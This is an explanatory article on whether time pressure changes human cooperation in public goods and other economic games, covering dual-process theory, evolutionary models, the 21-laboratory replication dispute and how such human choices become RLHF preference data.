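# Fast and slow human choices about cooperation as training data for AI

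## Cooperation games, time limits and how human choices become training data

People sometimes make different choices about cooperation when they must answer quickly than when they have time to think. Economists and psychologists study this difference with simple games for real money, in which each player can do what is best for the group or keep more for themselves. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more to their group than people who had to wait. The finding became influential, but Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories and found almost no difference between hurried and delayed players when they counted everyone, including those who missed the time limit.

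The subject matters for AI because many AI systems learn from human choices. A person compares two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one, and a developer trains the system on many such picks. If hurried people pick differently from people who reflect, the developer has to decide which picks to train on. A further complication is that what people do with their own money may not match what they say is right.

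### The games

The disputed experiment used a public goods game. Four strangers each receive $4 and privately decide how much of it, if any, to put into a common project. The experimenter doubles the total and splits it evenly among the four, regardless of who gave what. They play once, and no player knows which of the other people in the room are in the group.

A cent paid into the project becomes two cents, which four people share, so the giver gets half a cent back. If a player contributes c dollars and the whole group contributes C dollars, that player earns

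4 − c + C/2.

If all four players give everything, C is 16 and each player earns $8. If one player keeps the $4 and the other three give all of theirs, C is 12 and the project pays everyone $6. The three givers each end with $6, and the keeper ends with $10. If nobody gives anything, each player ends with the $4 they started with.

Keeping the money therefore pays better whatever the others do, because a player gets fifty cents more from each dollar kept than from each dollar given. But while the keeper gains $2, each of the other three players loses $2, and the group's combined earnings drop from $32 to $28. Psychologists call this kind of conflict a social dilemma. Horowitz and Michalaki, in *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, give the everyday example of clean energy, where those who invest too little go unpunished and still share the environmental benefit.

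Bouwmeester and colleagues explained all of this in their instructions to players, including the $10 and the $6, and stated that contributing loses the giver money. A contribution from someone who understood the instructions is therefore a real sacrifice. Someone who misread them and thought contributing would earn them the most money would contribute too, which is one reason the experimenters asked comprehension questions afterwards.

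Two other games come up often in this research. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so people who reject low offers are giving up money to refuse a split they dislike.

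### Intuition, deliberation and ways to induce them

Most experiments on hurried cooperation start from dual-process theory, the idea that there are two kinds of human thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call them Type 1 and Type 2. Type 1 processes run autonomously and don't need working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes require working memory and support hypothetical thinking, such as imagining the consequences of a choice before making it. In Evans and Stanovich's account, Type 1 processing produces a default answer, which Type 2 processing may or may not change. They dropped the familiar labels System 1 and System 2 because those labels suggest exactly two systems in the brain.

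This definition does not mention speed. Evans and Stanovich list speed among the typical correlates of the two types, and they call it a fallacy to assume that a fast answer must come from Type 1 processing. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, points out that dual-process theory does not specify how many seconds separate intuition from deliberation. If people under a deadline keep giving the supposedly deliberate answer, a defender of the theory can always reply that the deadline was too long.

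Some researchers doubt that fast and slow decisions rely on two different mechanisms. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive*, had 128 people choose between pairs of stocks using predictions from four experts of differing reliability. They asked one group to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The instructions changed decision times substantially, and the reflective group's choices were closer to the statistically correct ones, but the mix of decision strategies stayed the same. For most people in both groups, the best-fitting model was a single network in which pieces of evidence support or inhibit one another until one option wins. The study shows that decision speed can differ greatly without a detectable change of mechanism, but picking stocks is very different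 from sharing money with strangers, so the result does not settle how people think about cooperation.

It is safest to use "intuition" for quick, low-effort processing and "deliberation" for slower, effortful reasoning, and to treat speed as a sign of which one a person is using. Researchers disagree about which of the two favours cooperation. According to the social heuristics hypothesis, intuition leads people to do what usually benefits them in daily life, while deliberation leads them to do what benefits them in the present situation. Other theories attribute generosity to deliberation.

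Experimenters can't observe intuition or deliberation directly, so they try to push people towards one of them. Time limits are among the most common tools. In the replication of the $4 game, players in the time-pressure condition had to decide in less than ten seconds while a timer counted down, and players in the forced-delay condition had to think for at least ten seconds while a timer counted up. Experimenters can also impose mental load by giving people something to memorise, such as a pattern of dots, which leaves less working memory for the decision. Another method, depletion, gives people a task that taxes their self-control before they play. It is based on a theory, still debated by cognitive scientists, that all acts of self-control draw on a common resource. Experimenters can also tell people to trust their feelings or their reason, or ask them to write about a time when one or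 the other served them well.

Time pressure and depletion have different weaknesses as experimental tools, so *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, a study of prisoner's dilemmas, backed up its time-pressure experiment with a depletion experiment. It argued that response speed also varies with how torn people feel, how strong their preferences are and how likely they are to make a mistake in carrying out their choice.

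Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compared most of the tools in one online experiment with 3,667 participants. They judged the tools by participants' scores on five questions with tempting wrong answers. In one question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. Participants who faced no manipulation averaged 2.24 correct answers out of five.

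Telling people to rely on emotion lowered scores the most, by about half a standard deviation. A ten-second limit lowered them by 0.38 standard deviations, a five-second limit by 0.46, and memorising dots by about 0.2. Recalling a time when intuition succeeded had no detectable effect. Forced delays of 10 or 20 seconds and instructions to use reason did not change scores. Training people to spot common biases raised scores, by 0.58 standard deviations in its longer version. Asking for written justifications and paying for correct answers each raised them by just under 0.2.

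The result on forced delay matters most for cooperation research. When an experiment compares time pressure with forced delay, the delayed group may be thinking no harder than people usually do. Any difference between the groups would then come from the time pressure, not from extra deliberation, and an experimenter can't tell without a third group that has no time rule. In Isler and Yilmaz's data, time limits increased both the tempting, intuitive wrong answers and the untempting ones, which suggests that hurry also adds random error. People met the ten-second limit on only about 63% of the questions. A contribution to a common project has no correct value, so these figures apply to the $4 game only by analogy.

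### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people value to their comparisons, ratings or choices. Its best-known use in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including training on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, preference training handles qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

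The raw material is a pile of comparisons, each recording that a person preferred one answer to another. To turn them into scores, developers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give about 73%.

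In training, the developer works backwards from the human choices, adjusting the scores until the probabilities match those choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is very close to 1.

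The formula has no term for how long people thought. Suppose 73 of 100 unhurried people prefer A, while 100 hurried people split evenly. A reward model trained only on the unhurried group would put A about one point ahead, and one trained only on the hurried group would produce a tie. If the developer pools all 200 picks, A wins 123 of them and the fitted difference is 0.47, which describes neither group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from people who differ does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends partly on whom the developer sampled and how the model combines their answers.

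Giving each answer a single score also makes it impossible to represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes. A single pick also doesn't show how strongly a person prefers the winner, as Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. They propose recovering some of that information from response times with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for two options accumulates until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice.

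Time pressure is already present in ordinary preference data, whether or not anyone measures it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure, instructions, cultural context and ambiguity among the conditions under which people make preference comparisons, and warns that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

### Speed and kind of response

A rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers and a player who gives up part of $4 differ in more than how much time they have. The player makes a paid choice, which determines how much money the player and others take home. The rater gives a stated judgement, an opinion about what is right or preferable. Raters may earn wages, but usually not more for choosing A than for choosing B. Either kind of response can be fast or slow, and the table applies the four combinations to the $4 game.

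| | Paid choice | Stated judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | A player has 10 seconds to decide how much to contribute | An onlooker has 10 seconds to say how much a player ought to contribute |
| **Slow** | A player thinks for a while and then contributes | An onlooker thinks for a while and then says how much a player ought to contribute |

Experiments on cooperation mostly fall in the left-hand column and vary the speed. *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* had the same participants make choices in economic games twice, first under time pressure and mental load, and then with as much time as they wanted, across seven studies. Other research falls in the right-hand column. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled experiments that applied these manipulations to moral judgements about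 sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Within each column the kind of response is fixed, so an experimenter who randomly assigns people to conditions can attribute a difference to the manipulation.

That inference fails when someone compares fast choices in a game with slow statements about what is right, because the two differ in both speed and kind. Suppose hurried players contribute 50% of their money on average, and people who have reflected say a player ought to contribute 80%. That 30-point gap could appear whether reflection raises or lowers actual giving. If players who reflect contribute 45%, reflection lowers giving by 5 points, and reflective people give 35 points less than they say a player should. If players who reflect contribute 80%, reflection explains the whole gap.

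Even the third number doesn't show whether time to think affects statements and choices differently. If hurried onlookers said 75%, time to think would raise the stated standard by 5 points while lowering actual contributions by 5. Researchers could detect that difference only by running an experiment with all four groups.

People may also think differently when they make a choice than when they state how much others should give. Isler and Yilmaz found that paying for correct answers improved performance on their test questions, so real stakes can increase effort. They also caution that people's reports about themselves can shift towards what sounds desirable, and statements about how much others should give can shift in the same way. A fair comparison of choices with statements would therefore need to match the two groups on effort as well as on the time allowed.

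## Why hurried people might cooperate more, or less

An old view is that people are selfish by impulse and help others only when reason holds the impulse back, much as a dieter turns down cake. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* calls this the deliberate-morality view. If the view is right, anything that interferes with deliberation will make people cooperate less. The study's players did cooperate less under mental load.

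The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's rationalist account of morality leads to the even stronger prediction that promoting intuition should always undermine cooperation. But in *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments interact to shape cooperative* (2015), hurried and delayed players in India who had never played such games cooperated to a similar extent. This is some evidence against the claim that intuition always undermines cooperation, but one null result can't refute the self-control view, since the deadline may have been too long.

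### Habits from everyday life

Rand and colleagues' social heuristics hypothesis reverses the roles of intuition and deliberation. People mostly deal with family, colleagues and neighbours, who can return a favour, hold a grudge or talk to others. Cooperating with them is usually beneficial, so it becomes a habit. People carry this habit into anonymous one-shot games, which strangers play only once and where nobody can repay or punish anyone. A player who stops to think can notice that cooperating will bring no later benefit and keep the money.

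As Bouwmeester and colleagues explain the hypothesis, not everyone is generous by instinct, because people whose daily lives reward selfishness develop selfish intuitions. Deliberation in a one-shot game pushes everyone towards keeping the money, but only people with cooperative intuitions change their choices much. People should therefore give more, on average, when hurried.

A further prediction is that hurry increases giving mainly among people who trust others, because they have probably found that cooperation benefits them. Rand suggested that trust might influence the time-pressure effect, so the replication team measured trust.

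Experience with economic games should matter too. Someone who has played many one-shot games may have learned that cooperating loses money in them, in which case hurry should make less difference. In the Indian experiment, however, experienced players cooperated more than newcomers, and the difference was statistically significant only under time pressure. The experimenters still counted this as support for the hypothesis, reasoning that some experienced players may have developed an intuition for cooperating in this setting. If experience can either weaken or strengthen the habit of cooperating, it is a poor test of the hypothesis unless researchers know beforehand what the players have learned.

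Games in which players can earn more by cooperating provide a sharper test. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, separates pure cooperation, which is not in a person's own interest, from strategic cooperation, which can be. Deliberation should reduce pure cooperation but not strategic cooperation. This difference would not follow from the self-control view. By the same logic, players who wrongly believe that contributing earns them the most should keep contributing however long they think.

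*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) extended the hypothesis to any one-shot game, using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In this version, people who deliberate play an equilibrium of the game in front of them, and people who rely on intuition play an equilibrium of its real-life counterpart, which may be repeated and have somewhat different payoffs. In the $4 game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep everything. If the same four people played it indefinitely, contributing could also be an equilibrium, because anyone who stopped could lose the others' future contributions.

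In the published version of *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) later described these habits differently, concluding from a meta-analysis that intuition favours self-preservation: people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others and dislike ending up with less than others. This dislike could discourage a hurried player from contributing, since a contributor may end up with less than someone who gave nothing.

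### Bear and Rand's evolutionary model

Bear and Rand (2016) built a mathematical model in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* to study whether natural selection would produce people who are cooperative by habit and selfish on reflection. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) use it as their starting point in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*.

Two agents meet, and each can cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the agent c and gives the partner b. With probability p the agents are in a repeated game, and with probability 1 − p they meet only once. The usual values are b = 4 and c = 1, which give an agent these payoffs:

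| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One-shot game: agent cooperates** | 3 | −1 |
| **One-shot game: agent defects** | 4 | 0 |
| **Repeated game: agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Repeated game: agent defects** | 0 | 0 |

*Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) treats cooperation in the repeated game as tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. A permanent defector exploits a tit-for-tat player once and gets nothing afterwards. The repeated game has payoffs of zero because the defector's single gain and the other player's single loss both average out to zero over an endless series of rounds.

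An agent that relies on intuition doesn't know which game it is in, so it responds the same way in both. Deliberation identifies the game and lets the agent choose accordingly, but it reduces the agent's payoff. The size of the reduction varies between encounters because an agent may be short of time or busy with something else. In the standard version, it is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Each agent has a threshold, T, and deliberates only when the reduction is no larger than T. Natural selection acts on T, on the intuitive response and on the deliberate response to each game.

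Consider an encounter in which deliberation costs too much and the partner cooperates by default. If the game is repeated, cooperating earns b − c and defecting earns nothing. If it is one-shot, cooperating wastes c. Cooperation is therefore the better default when

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c,

which simplifies to p > c/b. With the usual values, more than a quarter of games must be repeated.

How much should a default cooperator pay to find out which game it is in? In a repeated game the answer changes nothing, because the agent cooperates either way. In a one-shot game the agent switches to defection and saves c. It saves the same amount whatever the partner does, since it earns 4 instead of 3 or 0 instead of −1. One-shot games come up with probability 1 − p, so deliberation is worth c(1 − p) on average, and an agent that pays more than that loses by it. The best threshold is

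T = c(1 − p).

With c = 1, T is 0.7 when p = 0.3 and 0.2 when p = 0.8. Deliberation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so these agents deliberate in 70% and 20% of their encounters respectively. They cooperate in a one-shot game only when they don't deliberate, which is 30% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. Agents whose games are repeated more often therefore deliberate less and cooperate more in one-shot games.

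Bear and colleagues call this strategy the dual-process cooperator. The only other stable strategy in the basic model is the intuitive defector, which always defects and never deliberates. It is stable at every value of p, because an agent surrounded by defectors can't gain by cooperating in either game. When both strategies are stable, the researchers compare their earnings in a population split evenly between them. The dual-process cooperator earns more once p rises above about 0.3.

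The basic model assumes that deliberation never makes mistakes. Bear and colleagues relaxed this assumption, and at p = 0.8 a small error rate has a large effect. An agent that identifies the game correctly nine times in ten saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 by deliberating. But it also mistakes some repeated games for one-shot games, defects, and misses out on earning 3, for an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.24. The agent does better not to deliberate, so it cooperates with everyone. Bear and colleagues also let intuition respond to cues about the kind of game. That can favour agents that intuitively defect when a game looks one-shot, and deliberation can make these agents cooperate more in games where cooperating benefits them.

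The social heuristics hypothesis is about habits that people learn, whereas the agents in these models inherit or copy strategies. Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, instead had each agent repeat whatever had earned it more. Their model still produced the switch from intuitive defection to dual-process cooperation. But having fewer neighbours hurt dual-process cooperators, whereas Mosleh and Rand had found that it helps them.

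### Objections to the model

*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) showed that natural selection can favour agents who use deliberation to override an impulse to defect. Bear and Rand had concluded that it never does, but the result depends on how the costs of deliberation are distributed. Under other distributions, selection can produce a dual-process defector, which defects by intuition and switches to cooperation after recognising a repeated game. A 2016 announcement of a talk by Jagau, in Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, gives hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution, as an alternative to evenly spread costs.

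A simplified example shows how a dual-process defector can be stable. Suppose that deliberation lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1 in 60% of encounters and by 5 in the rest, that p is 0.3, and that everyone is a dual-process defector who deliberates only when the loss is 0.1. A partner in a repeated game then cooperates 60% of the time. Deliberating gains an agent 0.3 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.54 on average, which is more than the loss of 0.1 but less than the loss of 5. When the loss would be 5, cooperating without deliberating would gain the same 0.54 but lose 0.7 in one-shot games, so defection is the better default.

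Mosleh and Rand concede the point about distributions. The model therefore shows that evolution could have made people cooperative by habit and selfish on reflection, but not that it must have. Whether it did would depend on how the burden of thinking varied in practice, which the model takes as given.

Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that altruists cannot survive in the model. An altruist would cooperate in a one-shot game even after realizing that defection has a higher payoff. This puts altruists at a material disadvantage in the model, so agents who defect even occasionally out-reproduce them until no altruists are left. Yet Myrseth and Wollbrant cite evidence that many people are altruistic. Some people pay to reward cooperators and punish cheats, and people who give to charity voluntarily show brain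 activity linked to reward.

A defender of the model could answer that it explains why a disposition survived, not how it feels to have it. Selection might have preserved sympathy because sympathetic people usually benefited from it. That would explain quick generosity, but not why someone who understands an anonymous game and thinks it over still gives. Population structure offers a partial explanation. In Mosleh and Rand's simulations, agents with very few neighbours end up in clusters of similar agents, so cooperators mostly meet other cooperators. With fewer than four neighbours and the usual payoffs, cooperation prevails even if no game is repeated.

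### Different speeds and different people

The self-control view and the social heuristics hypothesis could both be right about different degrees of hurry. *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, in which extreme time pressure and depletion made people more selfish, suggests an inverted U, with cooperation rising and then falling as people get more time to think. On this account, people need a little thought to recognise that a strange game resembles a familiar situation. Without time for that, they act selfishly. With slightly more time, they apply the cooperative habit, and with more still, they see that acting selfishly would earn them more. If so, a very short deadline could reduce cooperation while a ten-second one increases it. The idea is hard to test unless researchers say in advance where the peak lies, because almost any mixture of results fits some inverted U.

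Hurry may instead amplify whatever a person already leans towards. Krajbich tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. According to Quartz's *Psychologists say selfish people become even more self-serving in a time crunch*, some people consistently lean towards generosity over dozens of rounds and others towards keeping the money. Both groups fell back on their usual leaning when they had as little as two seconds to decide, and departed from it more often when they had longer. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) attributes the leaning to a biased starting point in a single process of comparing options, so its account doesn't require a separate intuitive system.

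The table compares what the accounts predict hurry will do to cooperation in a one-shot game.

| | Self-control view | Social heuristics hypothesis | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person who leans towards cooperating** | Less | More | More |
| **Person who leans towards selfishness** | Less | Little or no change | Less |
| **Average over everyone** | Less | More | Depends on the mix |

Suppose hurry raises giving by 10 percentage points among generous people and lowers it by 10 among selfish people. Average giving then rises by 4 points in a group that is 70% generous, falls by 4 in a group that is 70% selfish, and doesn't change in an evenly split group. Amplification could therefore explain why experiments disagree, and it is consistent with an average effect near zero, like the one Bouwmeester and colleagues found. Testing the idea requires repeated choices from each person or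 a separate measure of generosity, because an experimenter can't tell from one choice whether someone is generous or selfish.

### What a fast cooperative choice would reveal

If the self-control view is right, a quick contribution is good evidence that the person values helping others. On that view, hurry tends to make people more selfish, so someone who gives anyway either cares enough to restrain the selfish impulse quickly or has little of it to restrain. Myrseth and Wollbrant's altruists would also be acting on a value, and would make the same choice if they had time to think.

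Under the social heuristics hypothesis, the same contribution is evidence of a habit applied too broadly. An observer can infer that cooperation has usually benefited the person, but not that the person would endorse giving money to these particular strangers. The habit might even be one of trying to look good. In the hypothesis as *Rushing to appear virtuous* describes it, people learn that behaviour others approve of brings favours and a better reputation, until they respond in socially desirable ways automatically.

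If hurry amplifies existing leanings, a quick contribution reflects the person's default choice and is weak evidence of how they weighed this game's payoffs. Knowing someone's default can still help predict what they will do. Evans and Rand (2018) report that people consider fast cooperators more trustworthy than slow ones, which makes sense if they want to know how someone will usually behave.

We can't tell from a single fast choice whether someone acted on a value, a habit or a default, but it would help to see what the same person does with more time. Someone acting on a value should still give. Someone acting on an overextended habit should give less in a one-shot game, but not in a game where cooperation benefits them. A default is harder to identify because, if amplification is right, generous people should also give less after reflection. The clearest evidence would come from selfish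 people, who should give more when they have time to think.

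## Experiments that impose time limits, and the replication dispute

Most experiments on hurried cooperation randomly assign some people to hurry and others to wait, then compare the two groups' average contributions, rather than comparing each person's fast and slow choices. The comparison is fair only if the groups differ just in time. Much of the argument over the best-known result is about whether the researchers kept the comparison fair when they decided, after the experiment, whose answers to count.

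### The 2012 studies and the first objections

Rand, Greene and Nowak's 2012 paper contained ten studies. In some of them the researchers only recorded how long people took to decide, which can show that quick deciders give more, but not that hurrying people makes them give more. In Studies 6 and 7 they imposed time limits, having people play a single public goods game under either time pressure or forced delay. They recruited the players for Study 6 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and tested college students in a laboratory for Study 7.

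About half of the hurried players took too long. Rand, Greene and Nowak left them out, along with the delayed players who answered too soon. In this compliant-only analysis of Study 7, hurried players contributed 15.31 percentage points more than delayed players.

An intent-to-treat analysis instead compares everyone assigned to each condition, whether or not they obeyed. Bouwmeester and colleagues applied it to the original data from Study 7 and found that players assigned to hurry gave 49.4% of their money, while those assigned to delay gave 40.8%. The difference of 8.6 points has a 95% interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, from −1.84 to 19.00. This includes zero, so Study 7 on its own doesn't establish that hurrying affects how much people give.

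In *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered* (2013), Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and their colleagues reported five experiments on about 2,500 people in three countries, none of which confirmed the 2012 finding. They concluded that it was an artefact of leaving out the people who had answered late.

In *Rand et al. reply* (2013), Rand, Greene and Nowak reanalysed Studies 6 and 7 as their critics had asked and maintained that the effect was real. With all participants included, neither study alone showed a statistically significant difference, but the two combined did. A modest real effect could produce this pattern, since combining samples can reveal a difference too small to detect in either, but it is much weaker evidence than two separately significant results. The reply also cited a larger pool of fifteen studies and 6,910 decisions, in which time pressure again increased cooperation. Rand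 and several co-authors published that analysis in 2014.

The results seemed to depend on who ran the experiments. Isler, Maule and Starmer, in *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), counted 27 studies of time limits in social dilemmas in Rand's 2016 meta-analysis. Groups independent of the original team had run 12 of them, and none of the 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. This does not necessarily mean that anyone did anything wrong, because laboratories differ in their players, instructions and rules for excluding people. But it meant that pooling the existing studies would not persuade the critics.

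*Cognitive foundations of cooperation revisited* (Myrseth and Wollbrant, 2017) raised another objection, that Rand and his colleagues had inferred intuition from relative decision times and ignored absolute ones. An earlier version of the commentary, *Intuitive cooperation refuted*, reports that the vast majority of decisions took more than four seconds, even under time pressure. If four seconds is enough for deliberation, the experiments compared people who deliberated a little with people who deliberated more. The objection is hard to settle because participants spent some of those seconds reading the screen and entering an amount, and dual-process theory doesn't specify how many seconds intuition takes.

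### The experiment in 21 laboratories

In a Registered Replication Report, many laboratories repeat an earlier experiment, following a common plan that the journal approves before they collect any data. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, who had looked for the time-pressure effect without finding it, proposed one for Study 7. Rand supplied the original materials, vetted the plan and suggested adding the on-screen timers, which the original study lacked. Tinghög and Wollbrant, both critics of the 2012 paper, each led one of the laboratories. The plan made the intent-to-treat analysis the main one and required a compliant-only analysis if more than 10% of players broke the time rule.

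The laboratories tested 3,596 students in 12 countries, 1,804 under time pressure and 1,792 under forced delay. Only 34.1% of the students under time pressure decided within the limit, even though they could see a countdown, while 92.5% of those told to wait did so.

With everyone included, hurried players gave 0.37 percentage points less than delayed players, or about 1.5 cents out of $4. The 95% interval runs from −2.60 to 1.86 points. At the top of that range, hurrying would add about seven cents to the average contribution. The difference in the original data was 8.6 points, well outside the interval.

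The results in individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 points at Linköping University to 7.87 at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. A typical laboratory had about 85 players in each condition, and their contributions varied so widely that the measured difference between conditions would be off by more than five points about a third of the time. Bouwmeester and colleagues found no more variation between laboratories than they would expect by chance, so there is little sign that hurry increased giving in some places and reduced it in others.

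They then repeated the analysis without various groups of players.

| Players included | Number of players | Time pressure minus forced delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 |
| Only those new to this kind of study | 2,000 | −2.19 |
| Only those who understood the game | 2,304 | −0.64 |
| Only those who obeyed the time rule | 2,276 | 10.37 |
| Only those who met all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 |

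The difference stayed slightly below zero when the researchers excluded experienced players or people who had misunderstood the game, even though supporters of the social heuristics hypothesis had reasons to expect a clearer effect among those who remained. It became large and positive only when the researchers excluded people who had broken the time rule.

The effect of time pressure was also about the same at every level of trust. The researchers tested 13 moderators, characteristics that might strengthen or weaken the effect, first on everyone and then on the 792 players in the last row. Two of the 26 results had 95% intervals that excluded zero. The effect of time pressure was 5.46 points lower among people who knew others in the room and, in the smaller sample, 9.60 points lower among women than among men. About one in 20 such intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no moderator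 mattered, so neither result means much unless a new experiment confirms it.

### How selection can produce a ten-point gap

A difference of 10.37 points among 2,276 people is too large to dismiss as chance, but it could have nothing to do with time pressure, because excluding people who broke the time rule changes the two groups differently. It removes slow deciders from the deadline group but hardly anyone from the group told to wait, since slow deciders wait anyway and most quick deciders can hold back for ten seconds.

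Imagine a population in which hurry has no effect on anyone. Quick deciders make up 34% of it and always give 70% of their money. Slow deciders make up the other 66% and always give 55%. Random assignment puts the same mixture in both conditions, so the average contribution in each is

0.34 × 70 + 0.66 × 55 = 60.1%.

An intent-to-treat analysis correctly finds no difference. Now suppose that only the quick deciders meet the deadline, while everyone in the other condition waits.

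| | Average of everyone | Average of those who obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| **Time pressure** | 60.1% | 70% |
| **Forced delay** | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| **Difference** | 0 | 9.9 points |

The compliant-only analysis produces a gap of 9.9 points in a population where time pressure has no effect. If the 7.5% of people who fail to wait are all quick deciders, the delayed average drops to 59.3% and the gap grows to 10.7. Bouwmeester and colleagues' 10.37 lies between the two. Testing more people would only measure the same misleading gap more precisely.

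The example works only if quick deciders are more generous than slow ones. Rand, Greene and Nowak had found that pattern in the studies where they recorded decision times without imposing limits.

At the University of Copenhagen laboratory, the apparent effect of hurry depended on which players the researchers counted. The 107 hurried players gave 53.5% on average and the 109 delayed players gave 61%, so hurry appeared to reduce giving by 7.5 points. But the 42 hurried players who met the deadline gave 73.3% and the delayed players who waited gave 60%, so among those who obeyed, hurry appeared to increase giving by 13.3 points. The published averages imply that the 65 hurried players who missed the deadline gave only about 41%. One laboratory's figures are noisy, but the late players were clearly not a random sample of the hurried players.

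### Rand's response, and what a null result can hide

Rand published a commentary alongside the replication. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*, Rand was glad that the compliant-only result resembled the 2012 one, but accepted that the null result for the full sample raised "important questions about the existence of a causal effect." Rand considered the data ambiguous, since either a real effect or selection bias could have produced them, and added further analyses to argue that at least part of the compliant-only difference was real. The association, which publishes the journal, described the replication as "partially successful."

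The full-sample result is less decisive than it looks because an intent-to-treat analysis would find no difference between the groups if nobody obeyed either instruction, however strong the effect of real time pressure. Something close to this happened at the University of Allahabad, where only 8 of the 88 hurried players met the deadline. The hurried group took 41.1 seconds on average, almost as long as the delayed group's 42.5.

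We can work out roughly how large an effect the full sample could conceal. Suppose that what matters is whether someone decides within ten seconds. Under time pressure 34.1% did, but so did 7.5% of the people whom the experimenters had told to wait. The instructions therefore changed which side of the ten-second line people were on for about 26.6% of them. If deciding quickly made those people give 10.37 points more, the average of the whole hurried group would go up by

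0.266 × 10.37 = 2.8 points.

That is above the interval's upper limit of 1.86, so the replication is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the compliant-only figure. An effect of 5 points would raise the average by only 1.3 points, which is within the interval. The replication is therefore good evidence against a large effect of beating the deadline, but weak evidence against a small one.

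This calculation favors the hypothesis because it treats players who missed the deadline as if they had not been hurried. In every laboratory except Allahabad, the hurried group as a whole averaged between 11 and 16 seconds and the delayed group between 22 and 34. Many late players had evidently sped up but still missed the deadline. If the effect of hurrying is gradual, they should have become somewhat more generous too, and the full-sample average should have reflected this.

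Compliance also varied between laboratories, which allows another rough check. If players' lateness masked a positive effect of time pressure, the effect should be easiest to see where the fewest people were late. Compliance under time pressure was highest at the University of Nottingham, Pompeu Fabra University and Harvard, at between 45% and 48%. In all three, hurried players gave slightly less than delayed players, by 2 to 6 points. Each laboratory had so few players that these differences may be due to chance, but they show no sign of a hidden increase.

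Bouwmeester and colleagues also argued against attributing the compliant-only gap to time pressure. If time pressure made the punctual third give about 10 points more, but the whole time-pressure group still gave no more than the delayed group, it must have made the late players give about 6 points less. On the social heuristics hypothesis, this would mean that the instruction to hurry made late players deliberate more than people told to think carefully. That is possible in principle, but late players mostly took less time than delayed ones. In Copenhagen they averaged about 17 seconds, compared with 27 for the delayed group. Selection explains the same numbers without assuming that the instruction to hurry made anyone deliberate more.

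### An experiment in which people met the deadline

The cleanest way to resolve the dispute is to get nearly everyone to obey the time limits, so that it hardly matters whom the researchers exclude. Isler and colleagues did this in an online experiment with 935 people in the United Kingdom, who played a similar game but had 40 pence each.

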